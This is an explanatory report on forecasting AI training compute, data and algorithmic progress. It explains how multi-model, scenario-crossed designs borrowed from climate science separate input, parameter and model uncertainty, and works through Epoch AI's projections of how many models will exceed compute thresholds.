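# Forecasting AI compute, data and algorithmic progress with several models: separating uncertain inputs from uncertain models

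## What is forecast, and what is uncertain about it?

Forecasts of AI progress usually start from what goes into an AI system and use it to predict what the system will be able to do. Developers train these systems by having computers process a very large body of text, images or other material and adjust a mathematical model, over weeks or months, until it gives good answers. More computation, more material and better methods have so far produced more capable systems, and all three have grown steadily enough that forecasters extrapolate them to 2030. Their forecasts differ considerably, partly because they assume different growth and partly because they disagree about how that growth will affect what AI can do.

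### The quantities

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, is the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Much of that growth comes from higher spending. The cost of training has been rising about 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown roughly 1.5-fold a year since 2023.

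*Training data* is the material a model learns from. Researchers measure text data in tokens (words or pieces of words). The datasets used to train general-purpose models recently grew 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. That pace may not last. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the public internet holds about 10¹³ tokens of high-quality text and notes that some training sets are already close to that size.

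*Algorithmic progress* is the fall in the compute or data needed to reach a given level of performance. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. A common estimate for language models is that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, but Bengio and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with any factor from two to six. Other methods give even wider ranges.

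*Effective compute* multiplies training compute by the gain from algorithmic progress since some reference date. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁶ in last year's terms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year and calls this estimate conservative. Multiplying the two factors treats them as interchangeable, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that they complement each other, so one cannot simply extrapolate performance from growth in one of them alone over many orders of magnitude.

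Those four measure inputs. To measure output, many forecasters now use the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs the AI system on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected an error in its fitting in March 2026, so the exact values have changed. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of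 Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks.

### Who needs the forecasts

Developers have to commit money long before they know what it will buy. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Bengio and colleagues say a chip factory typically takes three to five. Governments and grid operators face the same delay in planning for demand for power. If current growth rates continue, the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and the median answer in an expert survey cited by Bengio and colleagues is that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of that year.

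Regulators also use these forecasts. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, the EU's AI Act treats models above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk. Grok 4's training run was about fifty times larger. The number of models that will pass such a threshold by 2030 depends on how compute grows, but whether the threshold stays useful also depends on algorithms. If algorithms improve at the top of the estimated range, developers could reach today's capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030, and a regulator watching only the largest training runs would miss those models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring has to start broad or broaden over time.

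### Scenario, projection, forecast

Suppose that at the start of 2026 two people, Mira and Tom, want to forecast how long a task AI systems will be able to complete at the start of 2030. Both start from a time horizon of five hours and use the same crude model. In this model, better algorithms double the value of a given amount of compute every year, whatever else happens, and every tenfold rise in effective compute makes the time horizon four times as long. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, though none is far from a published rate.

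Mira expects spending on the largest training runs to keep rising about 3.5-fold a year. Combined with better chips, this would increase training compute fivefold a year and effective compute tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over the four years. Tom thinks investors will lose patience and spending will barely rise. Cheaper chips would then supply nearly all the growth in training compute, which would rise 1.6-fold a year, and effective compute would be only about 100 times larger by 2030.

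Each spending path is an *input assumption*, a value or path that someone gives to the model from outside. A *scenario* is a chosen, internally consistent set of such assumptions, usually with no probability attached. For example, a scenario in which Tom's investors lose patience should not also assume a boom in data-centre construction. A *projection* is the model's result for a given scenario. Mira's projection starts at five hours and quadruples four times, reaching 1,280 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. Tom's quadruples only twice, reaching 80 hours, or two weeks. They have a *forecast* only once they put probabilities on the scenarios, say 60% on hers and 40% on his.

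Published work does not always keep projections, forecasts and scenarios apart. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of today's largest if investment keeps growing. It also argues that this growth will likely continue, which makes the projection a forecast, though without a numerical probability. Bengio and colleagues report an explicit forecast from a pilot study, in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years' worth of AI progress would happen within two years, and skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%. Alongside it, they report four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD finds all four plausible and gives none a probability.

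There is a good reason not to assign a probability to each level of spending, because spending is somebody's decision. A company setting its budget, or a government considering limits on chip exports, has little use for the odds of its own choice. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about bare probabilities in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They argue that knowing an event has a 20% chance is little help in judging whether a given action would change that chance. They prefer forecasts that answer conditional questions, such as how the path of AI capabilities would shift under a different level of investment.

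### Where the spread comes from

So far Mira and Tom disagree only about spending. If either used the other's spending path, their results would match. This kind of spread is called *input uncertainty*, or scenario uncertainty when the inputs are scenarios, and it comes from not knowing which input assumptions will hold. Small differences in the inputs are enough to cause it because growth compounds. *AI in 2030* gets its thousandfold increase from growth of four to five times a year, while Bengio and colleagues assume fivefold growth and get an increase of roughly 3,000 times by the same date.

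Suppose Tom changes his mind about the investors and accepts Mira's spending path and her ten-thousandfold rise in effective compute. But he no longer believes that each tenfold step lengthens the time horizon fourfold, and thinks it only doubles it. Four doublings from five hours make 80 hours, so his forecast is again two weeks, while Mira's is still eight months.

Here the two still share an equation and differ over one number in it, which is *parameter uncertainty*. It can be large even when the number looks well measured. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability score and models it as

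C = k log F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much a given proportional rise in compute adds to the score, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Estimating k takes models of different sizes that share one training recipe, and the paper had three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series. Their slopes were 0.12, 0.18 and 0.20. A lower slope means that compute explains less of the past improvement, which leaves more of it for algorithms to explain. With statistical error added, the yearly gain from algorithms came out anywhere between onefold, meaning no gain at all, and fiftyfold.

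Tom could also reject the equation itself. It assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in very large ones, but the paper it comes from lacked the data to test this in detail. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the savings depend heavily on scale, which no single value of k can represent. *Model uncertainty* is the spread among models given the same inputs. The line between it and parameter uncertainty is a little arbitrary, since a modeller can often turn a disagreement about the equation into an extra parameter, but it is useful to know whether a range allows for other equations or only for other numbers in the same one.

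How much models disagree can also depend on the inputs. In the model that Mira and Tom began with, algorithms keep improving at the same rate even if spending stalls. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If both rules match past growth, they both give eight months on Mira's spending path. On Tom's original path, the first rule gives 80 hours and the second about 25. A study that tried only Mira's scenario would therefore find no disagreement between the models. The part of the spread that comes from models differing more under some inputs than others is called *interaction*.

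Irregular variation from year to year would make forecasts uncertain even with the right inputs and the right model. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5-fold a year for chip performance per dollar averages over a period of almost no gain, up to mid-2024, and then a rough doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending. Such variation is hard to tell from a real change of pace, so one very good year is weak evidence that progress has sped up. To check its own method for detecting accelerations, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* generated artificial data in which progress never sped up. The method still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

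### What a single interval hides

Mira and Tom's joint answer is "between two weeks and eight months", whether they disagree about spending or agree on spending and disagree about what it buys. Waiting a year and measuring the time horizon would not distinguish the two cases either, because in both Mira expects 20 hours by the start of 2027 and Tom expects 10. If METR's tasks could reliably measure 20 hours, which they currently cannot, the measurement might show whose forecast was closer, but not why.

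This distinction determines what evidence is worth collecting. If the dispute is about spending, the evidence is in company accounts, chip orders and building sites, and much of it appears years ahead. One useful question is how long the leading developers' computing can keep growing faster than the world's total supply of AI computing. Epoch AI argues that these developers may hold a much larger share of that supply within a few years, after which their growth would depend on the pace of chip production, with capital spending on AI already near $1 trillion a year. If the dispute is instead about what the spending buys, resolving it requires experiments, such as training the same recipe at several sizes to estimate k more precisely, or testing whether new algorithms save as much compute in large runs as in small ones. Sarma and colleagues call the specific questions that timelines depend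 on "cruxes", and recommend finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values before trying to bring them to agreement.

The OECD's scenarios show how easily the two kinds of uncertainty can be mixed. In the scenario where progress slows, investors pull back because returns are falling, and larger training runs and reasoning systems also deliver less than people hoped. This is plausible, and one may well cause the other. But if 2030 turns out like that, we couldn't tell from the scenario how much each contributed to the slowdown.

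The idea of separating input uncertainty from model uncertainty dates back at least to *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015), which called for models that treat hardware as an independent variable, scenarios that allow for uncertainty about it, and empirical tests of different model structures and parameters. Climate scientists and epidemiologists separate the two with multi-model projection, which in its fullest form runs every model on every scenario (a *crossed design*). How far can forecasters of AI compute, data and algorithmic progress use this method to measure each kind of uncertainty separately? And does it still work when the models take their inputs from the same few sources and are fitted to the same short history?

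## How does a multi-model design separate inputs from models?

Mira and Tom could find out why they disagree by running both of their models on both of their spending paths and comparing the four results. A crossed design does the same with any number of models and scenarios. Most of the worked examples come from climate science, where research groups in several countries maintain their own models and run them on shared emissions scenarios.

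### The design

The organisers first fix the scenarios. Each scenario must specify every external input to the models, year by year. Every group then runs its model on every scenario, including the ones it finds unlikely. The results fill a table with one row per model and one column per scenario. If the models contain chance events, as climate models do with weather, each group runs each scenario several times from slightly different starting conditions, so each cell holds several results.

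The same models contribute to every column, so differences between column averages come from the scenarios. Differences between row averages likewise come from the models. Interaction is whatever remains in a cell after accounting for its row's and column's usual deviations from the overall average. Repeated runs within a cell differ only by chance, and climate scientists call this random variation internal variability.

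To put this in symbols, take one quantity in one year and let x(m, s, r) be the result of model m on scenario s in run r. A dot means an average over whatever it replaces, so x(m, ·, ·) is model m's average over all scenarios and runs, and x(·, ·, ·) is the average of everything. The four parts are:

Scenario variance: S = average over s of [x(·, s, ·) − x(·, ·, ·)]²

Model variance: M = average over m of [x(m, ·, ·) − x(·, ·, ·)]²

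Interaction: I = average over m and s of [x(m, s, ·) − x(m, ·, ·) − x(·, s, ·) + x(·, ·, ·)]²

Random variation: V = average over m, s and r of [x(m, s, r) − x(m, s, ·)]²

If every cell holds the same number of runs, the four components add up exactly to the total variance, T = S + M + I + V, and dividing each by T gives its share. *A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty in Climate Predictions* (Yip, Ferro and colleagues, 2011) sets out the formulas in this form, using a standard statistical technique called analysis of variance. The interaction term, I, measures how far each cell is from a prediction made by adding the model's average deviation and the scenario's average deviation to the overall average.

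### Two models and two scenarios

Suppose model A projects 1 under a low-spending scenario and 3 under a high-spending one, while model B projects 2 and 4. Both models are deterministic, so V is zero. The scenario averages, 1.5 and 3.5, are each 1 away from the overall average of 2.5, so S = 1.0. The model averages, 2 and 3, are each 0.5 away, so M = 0.25. There is no interaction, because B is 1 higher than A in both scenarios, so scenarios account for 80% of the variance and models for 20%.

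Now suppose the organisers pick a less extreme high-spending scenario, under which A projects 2 and B projects 3. The gap between the scenarios halves, S drops to 0.25, and the split becomes 50/50. The models haven't changed and still differ by exactly one, but a reader who saw only the shares would think that disagreement among models had become a much bigger problem.

The formula for S also weights every scenario equally, which is odd because the scenarios have no probabilities. If the original high-spending scenario had only a 10% chance, S would be 0.36 instead of 1.0, and its share would fall from 80% to 59%. M is 0.25 in all these cases even though its share changes, so it is safer to report the variances in their original units than percentages alone.

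An interaction appears if we return to the original scenarios but make B more responsive, so that it projects 2 and 6. The overall average is now 3. B's average is 1 above that and the high-spending scenario's average is 1.5 above it, so adding both differences to the overall average predicts 5.5 for B under high spending. B actually projects 6. The predictions for the other three cells are also off by 0.5, so I = 0.5² = 0.25, compared with S = 2.25 and M = 1.0.

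Whether this interaction appears depends on the scale used to measure the result. B's projection is exactly double A's in both scenarios, so on a logarithmic scale the gap between them is the same in both and the interaction disappears. Switching to logarithms can also create an interaction. The first example has none in ordinary units but has a small one, about 4% of the variance, in logarithms.

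| Case | A: low, high | B: low, high | Scenario | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 1.00 (80%) | 0.25 (20%) | 0 |
| Scenarios closer together | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 0.25 (50%) | 0.25 (50%) | 0 |
| B more responsive | 1, 3 | 2, 6 | 2.25 (64%) | 1.00 (29%) | 0.25 (7%) |
| The same, in natural logarithms | 0, 1.10 | 0.69, 1.79 | 0.30 (72%) | 0.12 (28%) | 0 |

Berrington de González and Cox, in *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes the effects add up. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with 1,000 artificial data points in which two causes add up on the logarithmic scale. A regression on the logarithm shows no significant interaction, but a regression on the untransformed result does. Some interactions remain under any change of scale. If A projects more than B when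 spending is high and less than B when spending is low, no rescaling will make their disagreement constant. Berrington de González and Cox also warn against choosing a scale only because it simplifies the result. A cube root might remove an interaction, but it may be a poor basis for interpretation unless the original quantity was a volume.

The choice of scale matters a good deal for AI because the inputs grow by multiplication. The two rules compared earlier for a slowdown in compute both gave 1,280 hours on Mira's spending path, but 80 and about 25 hours on Tom's. Measured in hours, the scenarios account for 99.9% of the variance, because the rules differ by at most about 55 hours while the scenarios differ by more than a thousand. Measured in logarithms, the scenarios account for 94%, because the threefold disagreement between the rules on Tom's path counts for more. Both answers are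 correct, but they suit different questions. Ordinary units suit a grid operator, which has to supply actual gigawatts. Logarithms are probably better for estimating how many years of delay a slowdown would cause, since under steady growth, increases by the same ratio take the same time.

### Fifteen climate models

Hawkins and Sutton (2009) made the best-known use of the design in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*. They wanted to know how much of the uncertainty about future temperatures better climate science could remove. They used 45 predictions for the twenty-first century, from 15 global climate models each run under three emissions scenarios (high, medium and low). The predictions came from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, an archive of runs that modelling groups make using common scenarios.

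To treat the models equally they used a single run for each model and scenario, so they couldn't measure random variation by comparing repeated runs. Their appendix A describes what they did instead. They fitted a smooth curve (a fourth-order polynomial) to each prediction over 1950–2099, took the curve to be the model's response to emissions, and treated the wiggles around it as random variation. They gave more weight to models that came close to the observed warming up to 2000, though the weighting made little difference. Then they calculated three variances:

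- for random variation, the variance of the wiggles, averaged over the models and held constant through time
- for model uncertainty, the weighted variance among the models' curves within each scenario, averaged over the three scenarios
- for scenario uncertainty, the variance of the three weighted multi-model averages.

They added these up to get the total, on the assumption that the three sources don't interact.

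The main source of uncertainty depends on how far ahead one looks. In the first decade, random variation accounts for 40% to 60% of total uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty dominates almost everywhere and accounts for more than 70% of the variance at high latitudes, where the models represent feedbacks differently. In the ninth decade, scenario uncertainty dominates over much of the globe, especially the tropics, but model uncertainty is still the largest source at high latitudes.

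The scenarios matter only later because emissions take a long time to affect temperature. All three lead to nearly identical global temperatures until about 2025, and they contribute very little to the variance for the first 30 years or so. Hawkins and Sutton therefore concluded that most of the uncertainty about the next few decades is of a kind that research might reduce. Better models can reduce model uncertainty however far ahead the forecast looks, and better measurements of the present climate can reduce some of the uncertainty from random variation over the next decade. A 20% cut in model uncertainty would reduce total uncertainty for the fourth decade by significantly more than 10% in many regions.

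There is no particular reason to expect the same order in AI, where a change in spending can have an effect much sooner. In Mira and Tom's crude model, the time horizons under the two spending paths already differ by a factor of two after one year.

Even within climate science, the ranking of sources of uncertainty depends on what is being projected. Hawkins and Sutton (2011), in *The potential to narrow uncertainty in projections of regional precipitation change*, repeated the analysis for rainfall and found scenario uncertainty to be small or negligible in every region, however far ahead they projected, except near the poles at the end of the century. Blanusa, López-Zurita and Rasp (2022), in *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events*, found that random variation is the main source of uncertainty about days of extreme rain throughout the century,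 outside some tropical regions. By analogy, finding that scenarios are the main source of uncertainty about training compute would be little evidence that they are also the main source of uncertainty about what AI can do.

Hawkins and Sutton acknowledged several weaknesses in their method. They relied heavily on an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning the models that climate groups happened to have built and run rather than a designed sample. They included models that had results for all three scenarios. These models did not seem to cover the full range of behaviour consistent with the observed record, and the analysis neglected several processes, including carbon-cycle feedbacks. It also used only three scenarios. Hawkins and Sutton thought each of their estimates was probably a lower limit. They expected better data to change the numbers but not the conclusion about the next few decades.

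They added a more basic warning that the analysis measures how far the predictions differ from one another, not from what will happen. A mistake shared by all 15 models would not widen the spread.

### Where the interaction goes

Hawkins and Sutton assumed that there was no interaction, but their formulas count any interaction as model uncertainty. In the earlier example, A projects 1 under low spending and 3 under high spending, while B projects 2 and 6. Hawkins and Sutton's method takes the variance between the models within each scenario, 0.25 under low spending and 2.25 under high spending, and averages the two to get 1.25. This is the model variance of 1.0 plus the interaction of 0.25. Yip and colleagues, including Hawkins, showed that model uncertainty under the earlier method always equals M + I.

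To separate the two, and to measure random variation directly, they needed at least two runs in every cell. Only seven models in the archive had enough, which left 42 runs (seven models, three scenarios, two runs each). Scenario uncertainty again dominated after 2050. The interaction started at almost nothing, grew to exceed random variation, and levelled off at about 5% of the total after two decades. Its size varied among the models. CCSM3, an American model, was relatively cool under the low-emissions scenario and relatively warm under the high-emissions one. Yip and colleagues think such patterns most likely arise because models handle the same inputs differently. But models that handle an input identically can still differ in how strongly their climate responds to it.

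For some questions the interaction is the only part that matters, even though it is only five per cent here. Suppose a government wants to know what a cap on AI spending would do. In the original two-by-two example, moving from high to low spending lowers the projection by 2 in both models. Their projections differ in level, which is all that M measures, but the cap has the same effect in both. With the more responsive B, the cap lowers A's projection by 2 and B's by 4, and the interaction term, I, measures this difference in effect. If an analysis merges M and I into one figure for model uncertainty, the government can't tell which of these situations it is in.

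Two runs per cell give only a weak estimate of chance variation. If the two runs are treated as draws from infinitely many possible runs, the formula for V gives, on average, only half the true variance. The statistician Paul Northrop tried all 97,200 ways of picking two runs per model and scenario from the archive and found that the results were sensitive to the choice. In their *Reply to "Comments on 'A Simple, Coherent Framework'"* (2013), Yip and colleagues accepted this. They repeated their analysis on six of the selections, found that their main conclusions held, and advised against designs with only one run per model.

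Many groups now run a single model dozens of times to measure random variation. *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (Gruber, Funk and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 runs of one regional model with the same equations and emissions. Subtracting one run from another removes everything they have in common, so half the average squared difference between two runs estimates the random variance. Large sets of runs also let researchers estimate how that variance changes over time. Blanusa and colleagues found that for extreme heat it rises considerably during the century, so it cannot be treated as constant, as Hawkins and Sutton did.

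### Distributions instead of scenarios

Three scenarios show what happens at three points, but not how likely each one is. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) uses probability distributions instead of scenarios. It compares six integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy use, the carbon cycle and the climate to study the costs of climate change. The models range from DICE, which treats the world as one region, to IGSM, which couples 16 economic regions to a full model of the earth system.

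Gillingham and colleagues vary population growth, productivity growth, and climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The first two are input assumptions, while climate sensitivity is a parameter inside each model. Hawkins and Sutton left every model with its own sensitivity, so disagreement about it counted as model uncertainty. Gillingham and colleagues vary it within each model, so much of that disagreement counts as parameter uncertainty instead.

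Running every model on thousands of random draws would have taken far too long for the larger models, so the team worked on two tracks. On the first, each group ran its model with five values for each of the three quantities, centered on its own baseline, for a total of 125 combinations. For population growth, for example, the values were the baseline and 0.5 and 1 percentage points above and below it. The team then fitted a quadratic formula to each model's results. For temperature in 2100, the formulas reproduced more than 99.5% of the variation on the grid, so the team could use them in place of the models.

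On the second track, the team estimated how uncertain each quantity is. Published population projections gave a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points a year for population growth, and an earlier study provided the distribution for climate sensitivity. They found no suitable published estimate for long-run productivity growth, so they surveyed economists and used the 13 complete answers to arrive at a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points a year. They then drew a million values from each distribution and put them through the formulas.

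The six models' median estimates of warming from 1900 to 2100 are fairly close, ranging from 3.6 to 4.2 °C. The overall standard deviation of warming is 0.95 °C, but the standard deviation of the six models' averages is only 0.26 °C. Using the differences among models to measure the whole uncertainty would therefore underestimate it by a factor of almost four.

The paper gives a fraction "explained by model differences" for each result. Its table labels these as fractions of variance, but a note underneath defines them as ratios of standard deviations, so readers need to square them to compare them with the shares in the earlier examples.

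| Result | Ratio of standard deviations | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output, 2100 | 0.14 | 2% |
| CO₂ concentration, 2100 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Temperature, 2100 | 0.26 | 7% |
| CO₂ emissions, 2100 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Climate damages, 2100 (three models) | 0.45 | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 (three models) | 0.80 | 64% |

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in money, done by one more tonne of emissions. Here the models' equations matter most, because FUND uses a different damage formula from DICE and WITCH, and its estimates are about a tenth of theirs. For almost everything else, the authors conclude that uncertainty about parameters outweighs differences among models. They call the usual practice of relying on the spread among models "highly deficient".

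That conclusion is right for the question they asked, but some features of the study reduce the share of uncertainty attributed to differences between models. The models start from baselines that give very similar results. The authors say this is probably because modellers have compared their models before and may have revised them. The distribution for productivity is also wide, and it contributes more than any other to the uncertainty about most results. If the 13 economists had been more confident, the models' share would have been larger.

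Gillingham and colleagues also assign the interaction to the parameters, because they count only the variance of the models' averages as model uncertainty. Yet the models respond quite differently to the parameters. An extra degree of climate sensitivity raises the temperature in 2100 by about 0.4 °C in the least responsive model and by around 1 °C in the most responsive. In the two-by-two example with the responsive B, the models' share of the variance would be 36% under Hawkins and Sutton's formulas and 29% under Gillingham and colleagues', from the same four numbers, and the gap would be wider with more interaction.

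### What the method needs

The arithmetic will produce shares from any table of results, so whether they mean anything depends on how the table came about.

The models need common input definitions. Gillingham and colleagues had planned to vary productivity directly, but the models represent technology so differently that no comparable variable existed. They varied growth in output per person instead, and asked each group to adjust its own technology parameter to produce the specified growth. The groups did this in different ways. Temperature responds much less to productivity in the WITCH model than in the others, probably because of how its modellers entered the change. The analysis counts this as a difference between models, although it partly reflects how each group interpreted the input. An AI comparison could easily have the same problem if "spending" meant the cost of the largest training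 run in one model and all investment in data centres in another.

The inputs also have to be *set outside the models*. Most of the integrated assessment models calculate economic output themselves, so the modellers couldn't enter a growth rate directly and had to adjust technology to reach it. The same problem arises if an AI model lets revenue from this year's systems pay for next year's compute. Spending is then a result of the model, and imposing a different spending path means switching off this feedback, which may be the feature that distinguishes the model from the others. Fitting a model to past data can also mix inputs into the model, though less visibly, if the fitted numbers already contain past growth in the inputs.

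*Full crossing* means that no cell is empty. If B's result for high spending is removed from the first example, A still projects 1 and 3, and B has only its projection of 2 under low spending. Both models now average 2, so the simple formula gives a model variance of zero, even though B is higher than A in the only scenario with results from both. Regression methods can handle some gaps, but with drawbacks. Effenberger and Knutti (2026), in *Uncertainty in wind and solar projections depends on global and regional climate models*, crossed six global models with six regional ones and had one run for each of 31 of the 36 combinations. They could not separate interaction from random variation, and some of the random variation was counted in the shares they assigned to the models. Blanusa and colleagues faced a bigger gap, because most modelling groups had made their large sets of runs only for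 the high-emissions scenario. They estimated scenario uncertainty from 14 other sets of single runs, so their scenario and model figures come from different groups of models.

Lastly, the *models have to sample the plausible range*. A single outlier can distort a small set. Blanusa and colleagues began with five climate models and dropped CanESM5 because its climate sensitivity was far outside the range that scientists consider plausible. Keeping it would have made model uncertainty significantly larger. Too narrow a set is harder to notice because the results don't show what a missing model would have added. Even a large set can be too narrow, because models from the same family can share biases, as Effenberger and Knutti point out.

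## How are compute and training data projected?

Mira and Tom fed growth in training compute into their model as a single number, which comes from another calculation with its own inputs. Forecasters estimate the compute of a future training run from the money a developer spends and the hardware it buys, and some then estimate the amount of training data from the compute. Because one model's output becomes another's input, an error in projected spending can also cause an error in the data forecast.

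### From dollars to operations

The compute used in a training run is

C = (I / p) × f × u × t,

where I is spending on the computing cluster, p is the price of one chip with its share of servers and cables, f is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, u is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and t is the length of the run in seconds. I/p is the number of chips, or cluster size. The ratio f/p is the chip's price-performance. A forecaster can start from spending or from cluster size, but using growth in both would count the same growth twice.

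Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives values for each term. At the start of 2025 the largest cluster cost about $3 billion. An Nvidia H100 chip cost $24,000 to $48,000 with its surrounding equipment and ran at 20% to 60% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At $36,000 per chip, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips, which would perform 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days of training at 40% of peak speed.

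| Term | Start of 2025 | Afterwards | How Epoch AI gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest cluster | $3 billion | $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion by 2030 | Chosen, one path per scenario |
| Price-performance | See text | Rises 1.3-fold a year | Extrapolated from past chips |
| Length of run | 100 days | Rises 13% a year at first, to nine months at most | Extrapolated, with a modelled ceiling |
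| Compute of the largest run | About 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Follows from the rest | Calculated |

Epoch AI derived the historical spending trend behind these paths from the growth of training compute, not from past budgets. It divided compute growth of 4.6-fold a year by the growth in price-performance and run length, which leaves about threefold a year for spending. Multiplying the growth in spending, price-performance and run length therefore reproduces the compute trend, so the result isn't an independent check on it.

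Direct measurements of spending give other rates, partly because they measure different things. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 2.5-fold a year and the up-front cost of AI clusters grows 1.9-fold, while its dashboard has training costs growing 3.5-fold. Over five years, 1.9-fold annual growth multiplies spending by 25, and 3.5-fold growth by 525. Two models that both take "spending" as an input may therefore be using different quantities.

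### Counting models above a threshold

Epoch AI built this calculation to estimate how many models a regulator would have to deal with if the law applied above a fixed level of compute. It counts only notable models, meaning state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important. Each model must also have its own training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because the developer made R1 by training V3 further.

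Epoch AI starts with the largest training run projected for each future year. It expresses the compute of past models as a fraction of the largest run of their time, using data from 2010 to 2024, and assumes that future models will be distributed similarly. It then adjusts the top of this distribution to contain a chosen number of models "near the frontier", meaning those with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Finally, it draws as many models from the distribution as it expects developers to publish that year and counts those above the threshold.

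Three of the six inputs differ between scenarios:

| Input in 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier per year | 3 | 11 | 56 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress is disappointing, developers finish the clusters already under construction, and investment levels off. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers compete at the frontier. The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 is about 10 in the conservative scenario, 30 in the median scenario and about 80 in the aggressive one. By 2030 the counts are 61, 235 and 528. The gap between the conservative and aggressive counts grows from 70 models to 467, but their ratio rises only from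 8 to 8.7.

The shaded band around each scenario's line is an 80% interval that covers uncertainty about price-performance, run length and the distribution of compute across models. It leaves out uncertainty about spending, the total number of models and the number near the frontier, because Epoch AI fixes those three inputs within each scenario. So the band around the median line has an 80% chance of containing the real count only if both the model and the median scenario's values for those inputs are right.

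Most of the uncertainty on the chart is therefore input uncertainty, whether it appears as a band or as a gap between lines. Spending and price-performance both come from outside the model, although the distribution of compute is closer to a parameter. The chart can't show model uncertainty because there is only one model. It also leaves out regulation, wars, natural disasters and any effect of one input on another. For instance, high investment might speed up chip design, which would make older chips obsolete sooner and favour shorter training runs.

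Because moving three inputs together makes it hard to tell which of them matters, Epoch AI also varied them one at a time. At first the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP is most sensitive to how many models are near the frontier, but by 2030 that input hardly matters, because the frontier will have moved far beyond 10²⁶. Spending matters less than the total number of models or the distribution of compute, even though the extreme scenarios for spending in 2030 differ 33-fold. The scenarios differ much more at a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP. The first model above it appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median and 2029 in the conservative.

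The conservative scenario combines low investment with a high concentration of compute in the largest run. Epoch AI notes that these aren't especially likely to occur together, and that it paired them because they give the lowest counts. That is reasonable for finding a lower extreme, but it makes the scenario a poor fit for the variance formulas, which weight every scenario equally.

Epoch AI tested its method by fitting it to data up to 2022, and separately up to 2019, then predicting how many new models in 2024 would exceed each of four high compute thresholds. The average error was 5 models for the two-year forecast and 8.5 for the five-year forecast. The test extrapolated total training compute directly instead of deriving it from spending and hardware. The result is decent evidence that the compute trend was stable, but little evidence of whether anyone could have chosen the right spending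 path in 2019.

### Starting from the total instead

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) addresses nearly the same question as Epoch AI. It starts with all the compute available for AI and derives the number of models from it, whereas Epoch AI starts with the largest training run and assumes a number of models.

They assume that this total grows 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from the compute forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario, and 6.3-fold, from past growth in training compute, with three times as much weight on the lower rate. They allocate 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among size classes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, a class of models ten times larger received roughly ten times as much compute in total, so they assume a factor between 8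 and 12.6. The largest single run gets between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. In each size class, the program draws models at random until it has used up that class's compute.

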